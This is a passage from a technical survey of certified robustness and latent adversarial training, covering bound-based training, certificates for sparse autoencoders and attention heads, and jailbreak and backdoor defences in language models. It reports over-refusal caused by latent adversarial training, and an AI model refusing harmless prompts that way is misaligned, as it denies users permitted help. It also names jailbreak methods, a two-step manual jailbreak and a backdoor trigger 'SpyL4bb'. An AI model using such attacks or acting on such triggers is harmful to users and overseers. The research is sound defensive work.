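*Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) treats the loss under attack and the IBP loss as two separate objectives. Its method, AdvIBP, computes the gradient of each and combines them into an update meant to lower both. In general, a small enough step against the shortest weighted average of the two gradients lowers both losses, unless that average is zero, in which case no direction lowers both. Estimating the weights and the gradients from the same batch of images biases the update, and AdvIBP uses a technique that removes this bias.

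The main procedure attacks the pixels. A layerwise variant attacks hidden activations inside enclosures, as COLT does. In this variant, loose enclosures made strong latent attacks easy to find, and the attacks ended far from the enclosure's boundary. Mao and colleagues likewise observed that latent attacks often don't end at a corner of the box.

Modestly tightening the enclosure won't remove an attack that succeeds deep inside it. In TAPS, the substitute gradient from such an attack also carries little information about how the lower layers should change to tighten the box. The upper layers then train against an activation that may not correspond to any permitted image. The attack has found a large region gap, and its loss is a poor guide to the worst case over real inputs.

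The same measurement takes almost no extra computation in latent adversarial training, because PGD already computes the length of $\delta$. If successful attacks usually stop well short of the limit $\varepsilon$, reducing $\varepsilon$ a little would still leave those attacks inside the ball.

### Results on photographs up to 2026

The table gives standard and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the upper figures from Mao and colleagues and the lower figures from Melis and colleagues. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR. IBP-R, the method of De Palma and colleagues, attacks a wider range of pixel changes than it has to certify and penalises undecided ReLUs throughout the network.

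| Method | Where it attacks | 2/255: standard | 2/255: certified | 8/255: standard | 8/255: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Listed in 2023** | | | | | |
| IBP | no attack | 66.8% | 52.9% | 48.9% | 35.0% |
| COLT | pixels, then hidden layers | 78.4% | 60.5% | 51.7% | 27.5% |
| IBP-R | pixels | 78.2% | 62.0% | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | pixels | 79.2% | 62.8% | 52.4% | 35.1% |
| TAPS | hidden layer | 75.1% | 61.6% | 49.8% | 35.1% |
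| STAPS | pixels and hidden layer | 79.8% | 63.0% | 52.8% | 34.7% |
| **Listed in 2026** | | | | | |
| IBP, retuned | no attack | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| Better of TAPS and STAPS, retuned | hidden layer, with or without pixels | 77.1% | 64.2% | 50.0% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | pixels | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| CC-DIST | pixels | 81.6% | 64.6% | 55.1% | 35.5% |
| AD-CERT | pixels | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |

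AD-CERT, from June 2026, is the method of Melis and colleagues, and has the highest certified accuracy at both radii among ordinary ReLU networks in their comparison. It combines IBP with adversarial distillation, in which a network learns from the outputs of another that already resists attacks:

1. Train a teacher network against PGD attacks.
2. For each training image, attack the new network, called the student, to find a harmful change to the pixels.
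3. Penalise the difference between the teacher's class probabilities on the clean image and the student's on the altered one.
4. Add the student's IBP loss with a weight $\alpha$, and update the student.

The teacher stays outside the bound, so it doesn't need to be verifiable. CC-DIST also learns from a robust teacher but copies its hidden features rather than its class probabilities. When Melis and colleagues trained both students from the same teacher, AD-CERT certified 65.2% of images at 2/255 and CC-DIST certified 59.8%. But they had chosen the settings for AD-CERT, and CC-DIST's own published figure is 64.6%, so tuning probably explains much of the difference.

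Tuning also complicates the older comparisons. It raised plain IBP's result by about three percentage points at 2/255, which is more than the gap between the 2023 STAPS result and any of the last four rows of the table. After retuning, the methods that attack hidden layers are within a point of AD-CERT, which attacks only pixels. Attacking inside a hidden enclosure therefore works for certificates about small pixel changes, but it has no clear advantage over attacking only pixels.

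Progress has been even slower at 8/255. AD-CERT certifies only about half a percentage point more than retuned IBP, although its standard accuracy is five points higher. SORTNET, which uses special neurons to limit how quickly its outputs can change, certifies 40.4% at 8/255 with a standard accuracy of 54.8%. Its result at 2/255 is weaker, with only 56.9% certified.

### Computed regions and regions set by hand

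In COLT and TAPS, the training region encloses the activations of a stated set of images, so it changes when $f$ changes. The final certificate concerns images, and the verifier can prove it without using the training region. Certified latent adversarial training instead uses a ball of chosen radius. Its certificate concerns edits to hidden activations, so it covers inputs only under the containment condition.

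With a fixed radius, training can also improve the bound without making the network more robust to any change in its input. Suppose that $g$ is the last linear layer, where the smallest margin over the ball is $w \cdot f(x) + b - \varepsilon\|w\|$. Multiplying the activations $f(x)$ by 10 and dividing $w$ by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every image, but it shrinks $\varepsilon\|w\|$ to a tenth and so raises the bound. Latent adversarial training with PGD has the same problem. COLT and TAPS avoid it because multiplying the activations by 10 makes the enclosure 10 times as wide.

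Freezing $f$ would close the loophole, but the lower layers could then no longer be trained to help the bound hold. Measuring the radius in units of the current spread of each neuron's activations would also prevent this simple rescaling. A third option is to compute an enclosure of the activations from a set of inputs and make the ball large enough to contain it. One proof would then cover both the inputs and the edits, but the larger ball would be harder to certify.

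### The cost in accuracy

Comparing the AD-CERT teachers and students separates the accuracy lost to a larger training radius from the accuracy lost to the bound. The teacher trained for changes of 2/255 has a standard accuracy (on ordinary images) of 88.7%, and the one trained for 8/255 has 73.6%. Neither teacher uses a bound, so this 15-point drop comes from adversarial training at a larger radius. Adding the bound lowers standard accuracy by 9.5 points at 2/255 and almost 20 points at 8/255. Accuracy under attack falls less, by 4.0 and 5.3 points.

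A stronger verifier would certify few additional images, because most of the lost accuracy comes from the trained network itself. At 8/255, the AD-CERT student withstands attacks on 36.7% of images and α,β-CROWN certifies 35.8%, so at most 0.9% of images could be robust but uncertified. At 2/255, the difference is 3.3%.

The main suspected cause of the lower standard accuracy is the looseness of the bound. IBP's errors grow exponentially with depth, so the IBP loss can be high even for a robust network. Training then uses capacity to tighten the bound instead of to classify images, which Mao and colleagues call over-regularisation. Their results support this explanation, since more precise estimates of the worst case usually came with better standard accuracy.

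Yet training with tighter sound bounds, such as those from linear relaxation, has consistently given worse results than training with IBP. Work cited by both Mao and colleagues and Melis and colleagues attributes this to optimisation: tighter bounds change less smoothly as the weights change, which makes gradient steps less reliable. IBP training also tightens the network's IBP bounds, which the other methods don't do. This is why the recent methods reduce over-regularisation with an attack rather than a better bound. Anyone training on a ball of hidden activations would face the same choice, and the linear relaxation that bounds a ball more tightly than IBP might not be better for training.

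Xu and colleagues found another problem with how training treats images the network still misclassifies. The loss pulls the whole region around such an image towards the correct label and away from the network's current prediction, which makes the output there unstable. When they used the network's own prediction as the label instead, the training error under attack fell sharply, but so did standard accuracy. As a compromise, they kept the correct label and added a penalty for changes in the output within the region. At 2/255, this raised COLT's certified accuracy from 59.6% to 62.8%, while standard accuracy fell from 80.0% to 77.7%.

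Hard labels may also push the margin too high, because cross-entropy with a single correct class keeps decreasing as the margin grows and never reaches its minimum. A teacher that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another class 0.05 sets a finite target for the margin between them, $\ln(0.9/0.05) \approx 2.9$. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes training smoother. But AD-CERT's advantage over MTL-IBP, which uses hard labels, is only 0.7 points of certified accuracy at 2/255 and 0.4 at 8/255.

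Developers can trade certified accuracy for accuracy on clean images by changing $\alpha$, the weight on the bound. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, Melis and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.05 and 0.0005. As $\alpha$ fell, accuracy rose both on clean images and under attack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped steeply once the bound had too little weight to keep the network verifiable.

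## How far has this been carried out on language models?

Researchers have computed bounds over activation regions for individual parts of language models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. For a whole pretrained model, the published certificates still depend on sampling at some step.

A transformer keeps one vector for each token, called the residual stream, which passes from block to block. Each block first adds the output of an attention layer to these vectors, which mixes information across tokens. It then adds the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.

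A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to reproduce a residual-stream vector using only a few neurons, called features, from one very wide hidden layer. Researchers label each feature by the inputs that activate it.

### Bounding the error of a stand-in network

An auditor who relies on an SAE's features needs it to match the model on more than a handful of test sentences. Ladner and Althoff therefore search for the smallest $\delta$ for which a verifier can prove

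$$\|h - \text{SAE}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in S,$$

meaning that no entry of the reconstructed vector is off by more than $\delta$ anywhere in the region. They do the same for transcoders, which reproduce an MLP's output from its input.

Ladner and Althoff build each region from sampled rewordings, because enclosures propagated from the input through the network grow too loose. In each sentence, they pick a word with many meanings, reword the text before it, run every version through the model and record the residual-stream vector at the chosen word. For the proofs, they replace the convex hull of these vectors with the smallest box that contains it.

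GPT-2's SAE has 24,576 features for a vector of 768 numbers, but only one nonlinear layer. The verifier bounds the input to each feature once, replaces the ReLU with a line plus an error, and multiplies the matrices on either side together, so it never stores a set with 24,576 dimensions. The median time on a laptop was 1.4 minutes per sentence and block. The method also worked on an SAE for Llama 3.2 1B with 131,072 features, of which only the 32 largest stay on. At layer 1 of that model, with one word replaced by a synonym, the median proved error bound was 0.23 and the median error an attack found was 0.06. With the whole sentence rephrased, they were 1.94 and 0.19.

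To lower the bound, Ladner and Althoff retrained GPT-2's layer-6 SAE with a penalty on the volume of the enclosure around its error. This set-based training cut the median bound by about 90%, to roughly 50. That is still large, given that in the median test sentence no neuron moves more than 0.69 from the centre of its range.

They also tried boxes in which every neuron has the same half-width. The table gives the median proved error.

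| Half-width of the box | Original SAE | After set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

In the smallest box, retraining nearly tripled the bound. A box this small is close to a single point, so the retrained SAE probably reproduces ordinary activations less accurately. Ladner and Althoff also report some loss of accuracy on clean sentences. The bound in the last row is far above the bound of 50 for boxes built from rewordings, although those boxes are often wider in their widest direction. Presumably, when a sentence is reworded, most neurons vary much less than the one that varies most.

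The auditor also needs the list of active features to stay the same, even when the error is small. A feature is certain to stay among the 20 strongest if fewer than 20 other features can reach its lowest value in the box. After retraining, only 2 or 3 of the original top 20 passed this test. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to GPT-2 itself, because it changes its next-token prediction for 21% of the one-synonym rewordings. The test may also be too strict, because it compares one feature's lowest value with another's highest, and these may occur at different corners of the box, or at corners that no sentence reaches.

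### Chaining blocks by containment

Separate results for each layer don't yet establish a result for the whole model. Ladner and Althoff plan to connect them by giving every block its own input box. The first box encloses the embeddings of all the permitted synonyms. For each block, the verifier encloses the possible outputs and checks that this enclosure fits inside the next block's box. If every check succeeds, the containment condition holds for all combinations of synonyms, including untested ones, and the error bounds proved in the boxes apply to all of them.

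The fivefold shortfall at layer 6 of GPT-2 means the present boxes are too small for this. Ladner and Althoff suggest giving the verifier more time, enlarging the next box, retraining blocks to be more robust, or tightening earlier blocks so that later boxes can shrink. In their measurements, increasing the half-width fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, increases the proved error 160-fold for the original SAE and 190-fold for the retrained one. The shortfall could also compound, because a larger input box gives a larger output set. If each of the 11 links between GPT-2's 12 blocks required another fivefold enlargement, the last box would have to be about 49 million times as wide as the sampled one.

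The chain would also have to include the attention layers. The existing proofs cover SAEs, transcoders and MLPs at one token position, but attention combines vectors from many positions, and each vector needs its own region.

### Adding up the blocks' errors

Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, connects the blocks with a single formula instead. Suppose that a copy of block $i$ differs from the original by at most $\varepsilon_i$ on any input, and that moving the input of block $j$ by some distance moves its output by at most $L_j$ times that distance. The number $L_j$ is called a Lipschitz constant. An error made in block $i$ then passes through all the later blocks, and each can magnify it, so the outputs of the two models differ by at most

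$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \varepsilon_i \, L_{i+1} L_{i+2} \cdots L_{n-1},$$

where $n$ is the number of blocks. Andric proved this in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The table shows how the bound grows with depth if every block has an error of 0.01 and the same Lipschitz constant.

| Lipschitz constant | 6 blocks | 12 blocks | 22 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 0.21 | 2.6 | 150 |
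| 2 | 0.63 | 41 | 41,943 |
| 100,000 | $10^{23}$ | $10^{53}$ | $10^{103}$ |

The work in the last row comes closest to a real model. Andric computed Lipschitz bounds between 160,000 and 600,000 for five of the 22 blocks of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The errors for these blocks were between 0.002 and 0.041, but the largest difference observed anywhere in the rebuilt model was 2.13.

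Another experiment suggests how far these constants overstate typical growth. Andric scaled the MLP output of block 15 to a third of its value, which changed the block's output by up to 4.26 and the final hidden state by up to 42.23. That is about a tenfold increase over six blocks, or about 1.5 times per block. This rate was measured on a few prompts and has not been proven for others, but a bound that assumes growth by a factor of 100,000 in each block will be vacuous.

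The inputs to the formula are also weaker than the theorem requires. Andric measured the errors on ten prompts with 251 tokens in total, whereas the theorem needs limits that hold for every input. The MLPs' Lipschitz bounds hold only within a ball of radius 1. The copied blocks have the same weights as the originals, so the errors reflect only numerical differences between two implementations. The results therefore don't show how the formula would perform with a simplified copy. Andric calls the guarantee "empirical local soundness" and distinguishes it from a formal proof.

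### Attention patterns in BERT-tiny and GPT-2

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* examines whether an attention head keeps its apparent role when its inputs change slightly. The region is a box around the token embeddings in which every entry can move by up to $\varepsilon$. The main property it checks is that the head still gives the most weight to the same token.

In the first layer of BERT-tiny, a language model with 4.4 million parameters, each attention score is a product of two linear functions of the embeddings. B's score minus A's, for any two tokens A and B, is therefore a quadratic polynomial, which a verifier can bound term by term. For example, if the difference is $-1 + 0.5\alpha_1 + 0.3\alpha_1\alpha_2$, with $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ between −1 and 1, it is at most −0.2, so B always scores lower than A. The softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the proof can leave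 it out. GPT-2 applies layer normalisation before attention, which adds an error term that the method also bounds by formula.

The boxes are very small. The two closest tokens in BERT-tiny's vocabulary differ by 0.030 in at least one entry, and the main experiments use an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 to 0.002, or 3–7% of that. Replacing any token, even with its nearest neighbour, therefore moves the input outside the box, so a certificate for one sentence covers no other sentence. In the first layer of BERT-tiny, both heads kept the same most-attended token at every position in the small box. The paper also tried a larger region spanned by five paraphrases, with up to 3,500 times the spread. Across three sets of paraphrases, one of these heads kept the same most-attended token at 43–57% of positions, and the other at 0–57%.

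The paper compares two attention heads in GPT-2's first layer, 0.1 and 0.10. Earlier interpretability research had classified both as attending to an earlier copy of a repeated token. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, the verifier certified head 0.10 on all 60 at $\varepsilon = 0.0005$ and on 95% at 0.001. It certified head 0.1 on one sentence at the smaller radius and none at the larger. At 0.002, it certified neither head on any sentence. The heads also differed on the unaltered sentences, where head 0.10 showed the expected attention on all 60 and head 0.1 on only 36, although the paper describes the gap as invisible on clean inputs. The perturbation test makes the difference much clearer, but an ordinary check would have given some warning.

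The table gives the share of cases certified and the share that survived an attack. The last row covers whether the model's next-token prediction stays the same, and the other rows cover whether the top-ranked token does.

| Model and part | $\varepsilon$ | Certified | Survived attack | Seconds per sample | Error term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 5 | by formula |
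| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 0.7 | sampled |
| GPT-2, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 22 | sampled |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 2,700 | sampled |
| GPT-2, next token | 0.002 | 40% | 90% | 22 | sampled |

An appendix gives the time for GPT-2's second layer as about 220 seconds, rather than 22. The third layer was tested on only one sentence, where the certified share was 27.1% and the surviving share was 62.5%.

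### Sampled error estimates and the word "sound"

Beyond the first layer, the method approximates all the earlier layers by a linear function, using their gradients at the original sentence. The error of this approximation in output $i$ is at most

$$\varepsilon \cdot \max_{z \in S} \|\nabla f_i(z) - \nabla f_i(x_0)\|_1,$$

where $x_0$ is the original embedding. Nobody has a tight formula for this maximum in a transformer, so the paper computes the gradients at 30 points in the region, takes the largest change and enlarges it by a safety factor.

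The largest value among 30 samples, like the result of an attack, is only a lower limit on the maximum. A safety factor may raise the estimate above the true value, but this is not proven. With a factor of 1.5, two certificates for GPT-2's next token were false, because an attack inside the region changed the prediction. A factor of 2 removed both errors and reduced the certified share at the largest radius from 54% to 40%. The paper reports no further errors, but the new factor was chosen in response to these failures, so repeating the test on the same sentences is weak evidence that the factor is large enough elsewhere.

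As a fallback, the paper offers a formula based on Lipschitz constants. On a four-layer test model with $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the formula bounds the error at 1.15 after one layer, 10.7 after two and 125 after three. The corresponding sampled estimates are 0.0046, 0.013 and 0.061. The sampled estimates are at most 1.33% of the proved bound, which the paper counts in their favour, but an estimate far below a loose upper bound can also be below the true error, and so unsound. Using the formula instead would restore soundness, but an allowance of 125 rules out nothing, because layer normalisation keeps each of this model's eight activations within about 2.6 of zero before the final rescaling.

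Even the first-layer results need checking. The paper also tests whether a head keeps a minimum share of its attention on chosen tokens. For GPT-2's first layer at $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the paper reports certifying this property in 85.4% of 480 cases, but only 44.8% survived an attack. A sound method can't certify a case that an attack has broken, so either the program has an error or the two figures measure different things. The paper's explanation, that the attack finds perturbations which random sampling misses, doesn't resolve the conflict. The first-layer results for the favourite token show no such contradiction.

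Ladner and Althoff also sample, but only to choose the region. A rewording they didn't sample may fall outside their box, but the proof still holds for every point inside it. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, sampling affects the bound itself, so the claim about points inside the region can be false. Ladner and Althoff also used Lean to check the steps they added to the verifier.

Other work uses the same vocabulary for averages and probabilities. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, use held-out data to bound a model's expected loss through its SAE reconstruction. Expected loss can be low even if some activation in a region leads to a very bad output. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the probability of rare unsafe outputs, which also doesn't limit how bad the output can be at the worst point of a region.

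### Tighter bounds for single attention heads

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) bounds one attention head at a time and proves how far the bound can lie above the true worst case. The method jointly tracks where a head attends and what it reads there. Linear relaxation instead bounds each operation separately and adds up the worst cases, which might not be able to occur together.

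The extra error shrinks with the square of the region's radius, while the distance the head's output can move shrinks roughly in proportion to the radius, so the bound is relatively more accurate for smaller regions. With IBP, the error remains a fixed fraction of that distance however small the region is. Ataei's bound was tighter than two standard forms of linear relaxation on all of GPT-2 small's heads, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

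Ataei also shows that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard with as few as two tokens if the query (the vector that determines where a token attends) can vary within a box, but takes polynomial time if the query is fixed. The exact worst case over a list of token substitutions can also be found efficiently, even if the substitutions change the query. For text, a list of synonyms describes the intended inputs better than a box around their embeddings, so using the list excludes some unreachable activations and saves some computation. This approach applies directly only in the first layer. In later layers, a substitution changes the vectors at many positions, and the bound for a head covers only the inputs that reach that head.

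### The size of the models

GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, is the largest model in these works with a certificate for the output of the whole model, and that certificate depends on sampled estimates. The chat models that Mishra and colleagues and Abbas and colleagues studied after latent adversarial training have 7 to 8 billion parameters, about 60 times as many. Kimi K2, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 small, though it uses only 32 billion per token.

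Proving properties of a single component is easier than a model's parameter count suggests. The computation needed for Ladner and Althoff's method depends on the width of the residual stream and the number of SAE features, and a model with more blocks needs more separate proofs. They regard extending the method to other architectures as mainly an engineering task. But they found looser bounds for the SAEs of newer models, in which features switch on abruptly or only a limited number can be active at once, and they recommend designing such networks with verification in mind.

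Depth is harder to deal with, even when there is enough memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the bound calculation for small digit classifiers across two GPUs, which forced them to use IBP for some intermediate bounds. The final bounds differed from the single-GPU ones by less than a millionth in the shallowest network, by up to 5.6 in one twice as deep, and by up to 792 in one three times as deep. Splitting only the weight storage left the bounds unchanged but reduced peak memory by less.

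## What would a certificate add to latent adversarial training?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) already makes models more robust without requiring a proof. A certificate would strengthen one part of the argument that a model is safe, the claim that no perturbation within the chosen limit makes it misbehave.

### Results without a certificate

Casper and colleagues ran their trojan test on one image task and two text tasks. On the image task and one of the text tasks, they also tried attacks that the training had not used. They trained with attacks on inputs, with attacks on hidden activations and, as a control, with random changes to the activations. For text, the input attacks changed the word embeddings.

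The image classifier gained most from latent attacks. On 18 kinds of attack that no training run had used, training on latent attacks improved the trade-off between accuracy and robustness 68% more than training on input attacks did. Most of the models trained on input attacks became less robust to these 18 kinds than they had been before. On a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, latent attacks did only about 1% better than embedding attacks, both for adversarial texts written by people and for trojans.

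The third task used the chat model Llama 2 7B, with trojans that made it answer a keyword such as "bravo" with a nonsense sentence. LAT removed the same trojans better than embedding attacks did when the further training used one dataset, and worse when it used another. The cases in which LAT strengthened a trojan also come from this task. With some settings and stopping times, embedding attacks and random perturbations strengthened trojans too, so the latent attack can't be the whole cause.

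In these experiments the adversary only tried to make the good answer less likely. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gave the adversary a specific harmful answer to aim for, and trained the model to refuse anyway. The table shows how often jailbreaks then succeeded against Llama 3 8B. The last column gives the results for refusal training combined with attacks on both the embeddings and the hidden layers.

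| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Another model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Optimised trigger words (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

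The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak it by hand, for instance by asking in one prompt about the history of Molotov cocktails and then how to make one.

Their backdoor experiment comes closer to the failures that worried Christiano. They took five language models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers whenever a secret trigger appeared, and tried to remove the behaviour without using the trigger. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. For the trigger "SpyL4bb", ordinary preference training raised the average score from −6.95 to −1.27, and adding latent attacks raised it to 2.78. Latent attacks helped with all five backdoors. The training used examples of harmful text, so it relied on a rough idea of what the backdoor would do, but not of what would trigger it.

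Using latent attacks during unlearning also made it harder to restore the knowledge a model had been trained to forget. Retraining repeatedly on two examples recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance after ordinary unlearning and 59.9% after unlearning with LAT.

### The method in 2026

LAT is now a standard baseline, and newer work has measured its side effects. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, LAT raised Llama 3.1 8B's safety score from 67.5 to 99.8, but its score for following instructions fell from 84.5 to 17.4, and the fluency of its replies to harmful requests fell from 99.8 to 31.6. The same settings did little damage to Qwen 2.5 7B but raised its safety score only from 53.3 to 79.5. The paper's training formula, unlike that of Sheshadri and colleagues, has no term for harmless prompts, which may explain some of the damage. *Efficient Safety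 Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* found that standard LAT raised Qwen3 8B's refusal rate from 53% to 99% on a set of harmless prompts that sound toxic.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that the usual adversary is too narrow because it always aims for a fixed harmful reply. This teaches the model to resist direct compliance, but real jailbreaks also work through role-play, code or other languages. Their adversary has no target reply. It searches for several directions that, when added to the activations at an early layer, cause large and differing shifts at a deeper layer. The model then learns to refuse under all of them. Chen and colleagues report that this method produced more varied harmful replies during training and a model that was harder to jailbreak.

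Other work tries to reduce the computation needed for the search. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers built on language models, and estimates that eight steps of PGD take about two thirds of LAT's computation. Full LAT reduced the success rate of suffix attacks on a Llama 3.1 8B classifier of film reviews from 97% to 2%.

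The settings vary between projects. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses LAT to stop language models from leaking information, and its radius is much smaller than in the work on jailbreaks.

| Work | Models | Perturbed layers | Radius | PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues, jailbreaks | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B | 8, 16, 24, 30 | chosen by trial | not fixed across tasks |
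| *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* | four models, 2 to 9 billion parameters | embedding, 8, 16, 24 | 6.0 | 16 |
| *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* | Qwen3 8B, Llama 3 8B | embedding, 8, 16, 24, 30 | 6.0 | 16 |
| *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* | three models, 7 to 9 billion parameters | four, at about 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of depth | 2.0 | 8 |

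Nobody has a principled way to choose the radius, and Casper and colleagues found it difficult even to interpret. Because natural activations generally grow from layer to layer, a radius of 6.0 is a larger relative change at the embedding layer than at layer 24. The same radius can also be a different relative change in two models whose activations differ in size, which may be one reason identical settings affected Llama and Qwen so differently.

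### What a proof over the same perturbations would establish

A one-neuron model shows what a bound can add. Let $h$ be 0 on ordinary prompts, let a trigger raise it to 5, and let the harm in the output be

$$y = \text{ReLU}(h - 3).$$

With a radius of 2, the output is 0 everywhere in the region, and a bound proves this. With a radius of 4, the true worst case is 1, at $h = 4$. PGD starting from $h = 0$ stays there because the slope is zero, so the loss is zero and training changes nothing. A sound bound returns 1, and training can use the bound's gradient to lower it by raising the threshold from 3 to 4. After that change, the output is 0 throughout the region and the certificate holds, but the trigger at $h = 5$ still produces an output of 1, down from 2, so training on the bound has weakened the backdoor without removing it.

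The zero slope is an extreme case, but search quality also matters in real models. To save computation, He and colleagues ran the search on a pruned copy of a 1.4-billion-parameter classifier and trained the full model against what it found. When a quarter of the copy's MLP neurons were removed, suffix attacks on the trained model succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 26% when the copy was unpruned. When half were removed, they succeeded 89% of the time. Training against a weak search can leave a model almost undefended. A bound would not have this problem if it were tight enough to be useful.

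The search may also leave much of the permitted region unexplored. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* gives a learning rate of 0.001 for its 16 steps. If the search starts at zero and each step moves every neuron by about the learning rate, as with some common optimisers, one token's vector of 4,096 numbers moves by at most about $16 \times 0.001 \times \sqrt{4096} \approx 1.0$. That is about a sixth of the way to the edge if the limit of 6.0 applies to each token separately. If the limit applies to a whole prompt of 100 tokens, the search can reach the edge, because the combined movement can be ten times as long. A certificate would have to specify which limit it uses, and would then cover the whole region within that limit.

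The proof would also be harder than one over a single ball. Current LAT perturbs several layers at once, so the activations at layer 16, for example, are

$$h_{16} = g_{8 \to 16}(h_8 + \delta_8) + \delta_{16},$$

where $g_{8 \to 16}$ stands for the layers in between. The verifier must carry the first ball forward, enlarge the result by the second ball and continue. When the perturbed layers include the embeddings, the proof has to pass through the whole network, so it loses the advantage of starting in the middle. No verifier can yet do this soundly for models of this size.

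#### Inputs outside the ball

Even a complete proof would not cover a trigger that moves the activations further than the radius, and LAT does not keep triggers within that radius. A backdoor in the lower layers can change the activations by any amount when its trigger appears, so the trojan could survive, or even grow stronger, while the certificate stayed valid.

The proof also wouldn't show which prompts lie inside the ball. Prompts of a different length are certainly outside, because a prompt's activations consist of one vector per token, so a ball around a 50-token prompt contains only the activations of 50-token prompts. In a chat model, which reads from left to right, an appended suffix doesn't change the vectors of the tokens before it and acts entirely through new vectors that the ball doesn't include. A verifier could allow for this by adding a fixed number of placeholder tokens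 and letting their vectors vary. The number of tokens matters. When He and colleagues extended their defence from the last token to the last 20, the success rate of suffix attacks on the 1.4-billion-parameter classifier fell from 61% to 26%.

The opposite problem can arise at the embedding layer. If the radius is larger than the distances between word embeddings, the ball around a harmful prompt also contains harmless prompts of the same length, so no useful model could refuse throughout it. The same conflict limits the radius at any layer. If a harmful prompt and a harmless one have activations a distance $D$ apart, and the model must refuse within $\varepsilon$ of the first and help within $\varepsilon$ of the second, then $\varepsilon$ must be less than $D/2$.

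#### A stand-in for the real threat

Casper and colleagues do not expect real attackers to reach the hidden activations. They train the model to resist perturbations there only so that it will also resist unfamiliar inputs. Their results and those of Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that this often works. The backdoor results are valuable because they test the model on real triggers, whether or not those triggers fall inside the training ball. A certificate would prove that the model resists the perturbations, but the evidence that it also resists unfamiliar inputs would still come from experiments.

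A stronger guarantee against latent attacks does not necessarily make a model more robust to real ones. The image classifiers that became less robust to unfamiliar attacks had been trained specifically to resist another kind. Casper and colleagues warn that robustness to latent attacks could create a false sense of security, and a certificate could add to it if people mistook it for a proof about prompts.

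A certificate would still help diagnose failures. When a jailbreak succeeds against an ordinary LAT model, the developer doesn't know whether the search missed a perturbation inside the ball or the prompt's activations fell outside it. A valid certificate for the behaviour in question would show that the activations fell outside. The developer should then change the region, since a longer search inside it would find nothing.

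### Which property to prove

For a classifier, the property to certify is a positive margin throughout the region. A chat model writes one token at a time, and bounds on its next-token scores are equally well defined.

Such limits can even cover a complete refusal. Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be the tokens of a chosen refusal, ending with the token that stops the reply. For each position $t$, the verifier supplies the first $t-1$ tokens and tries to prove that

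$$\text{score}(c_t) > \text{score of every other token, for every permitted perturbation.}$$

If all $n$ proofs succeed, a model that always picks the highest-scoring token will write exactly this refusal for every activation in the region. If the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, the verifier needs a lower bound on each probability. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of at least 99%, the whole refusal has a probability of at least $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%, and the proofs don't restrict what the model writes in the remaining cases.

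Proving that one particular harmful reply is unlikely would be much weaker than proving that a refusal is likely. A million rewordings of that reply, each with a probability just under one in a million, can together make a harmful reply almost certain. Chen and colleagues criticise the search for the same narrowness. A proof that a refusal is likely avoids this problem because it limits the total probability of all harmful replies.

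The drawback is that the model must use the same words everywhere in the region. A model that refused politely in one part and curtly in another would fail the test. The requirement makes little sense for harmless questions, which have many good answers.

People want a property closer to "the model behaves acceptably throughout a long conversation". With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible replies of 100 tokens, and nobody has written down which of them are acceptable. A simpler rule such as "never writes this word" is also hard to certify. It limits only one score, but the limit has to hold after every text the model might have written so far, and each text produces new activations.

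### Does the missing specification defeat verification?

A reader of Christiano's 2018 discussion of worst-case failures objected that verification needs a precise specification of what we want, and that nobody being able to write one is a central difficulty in AI safety. The reader allowed that verification might transfer a guarantee from one model to another, but expected this to be very resource-intensive, since most methods rely on fast, unlimited access to the specification.

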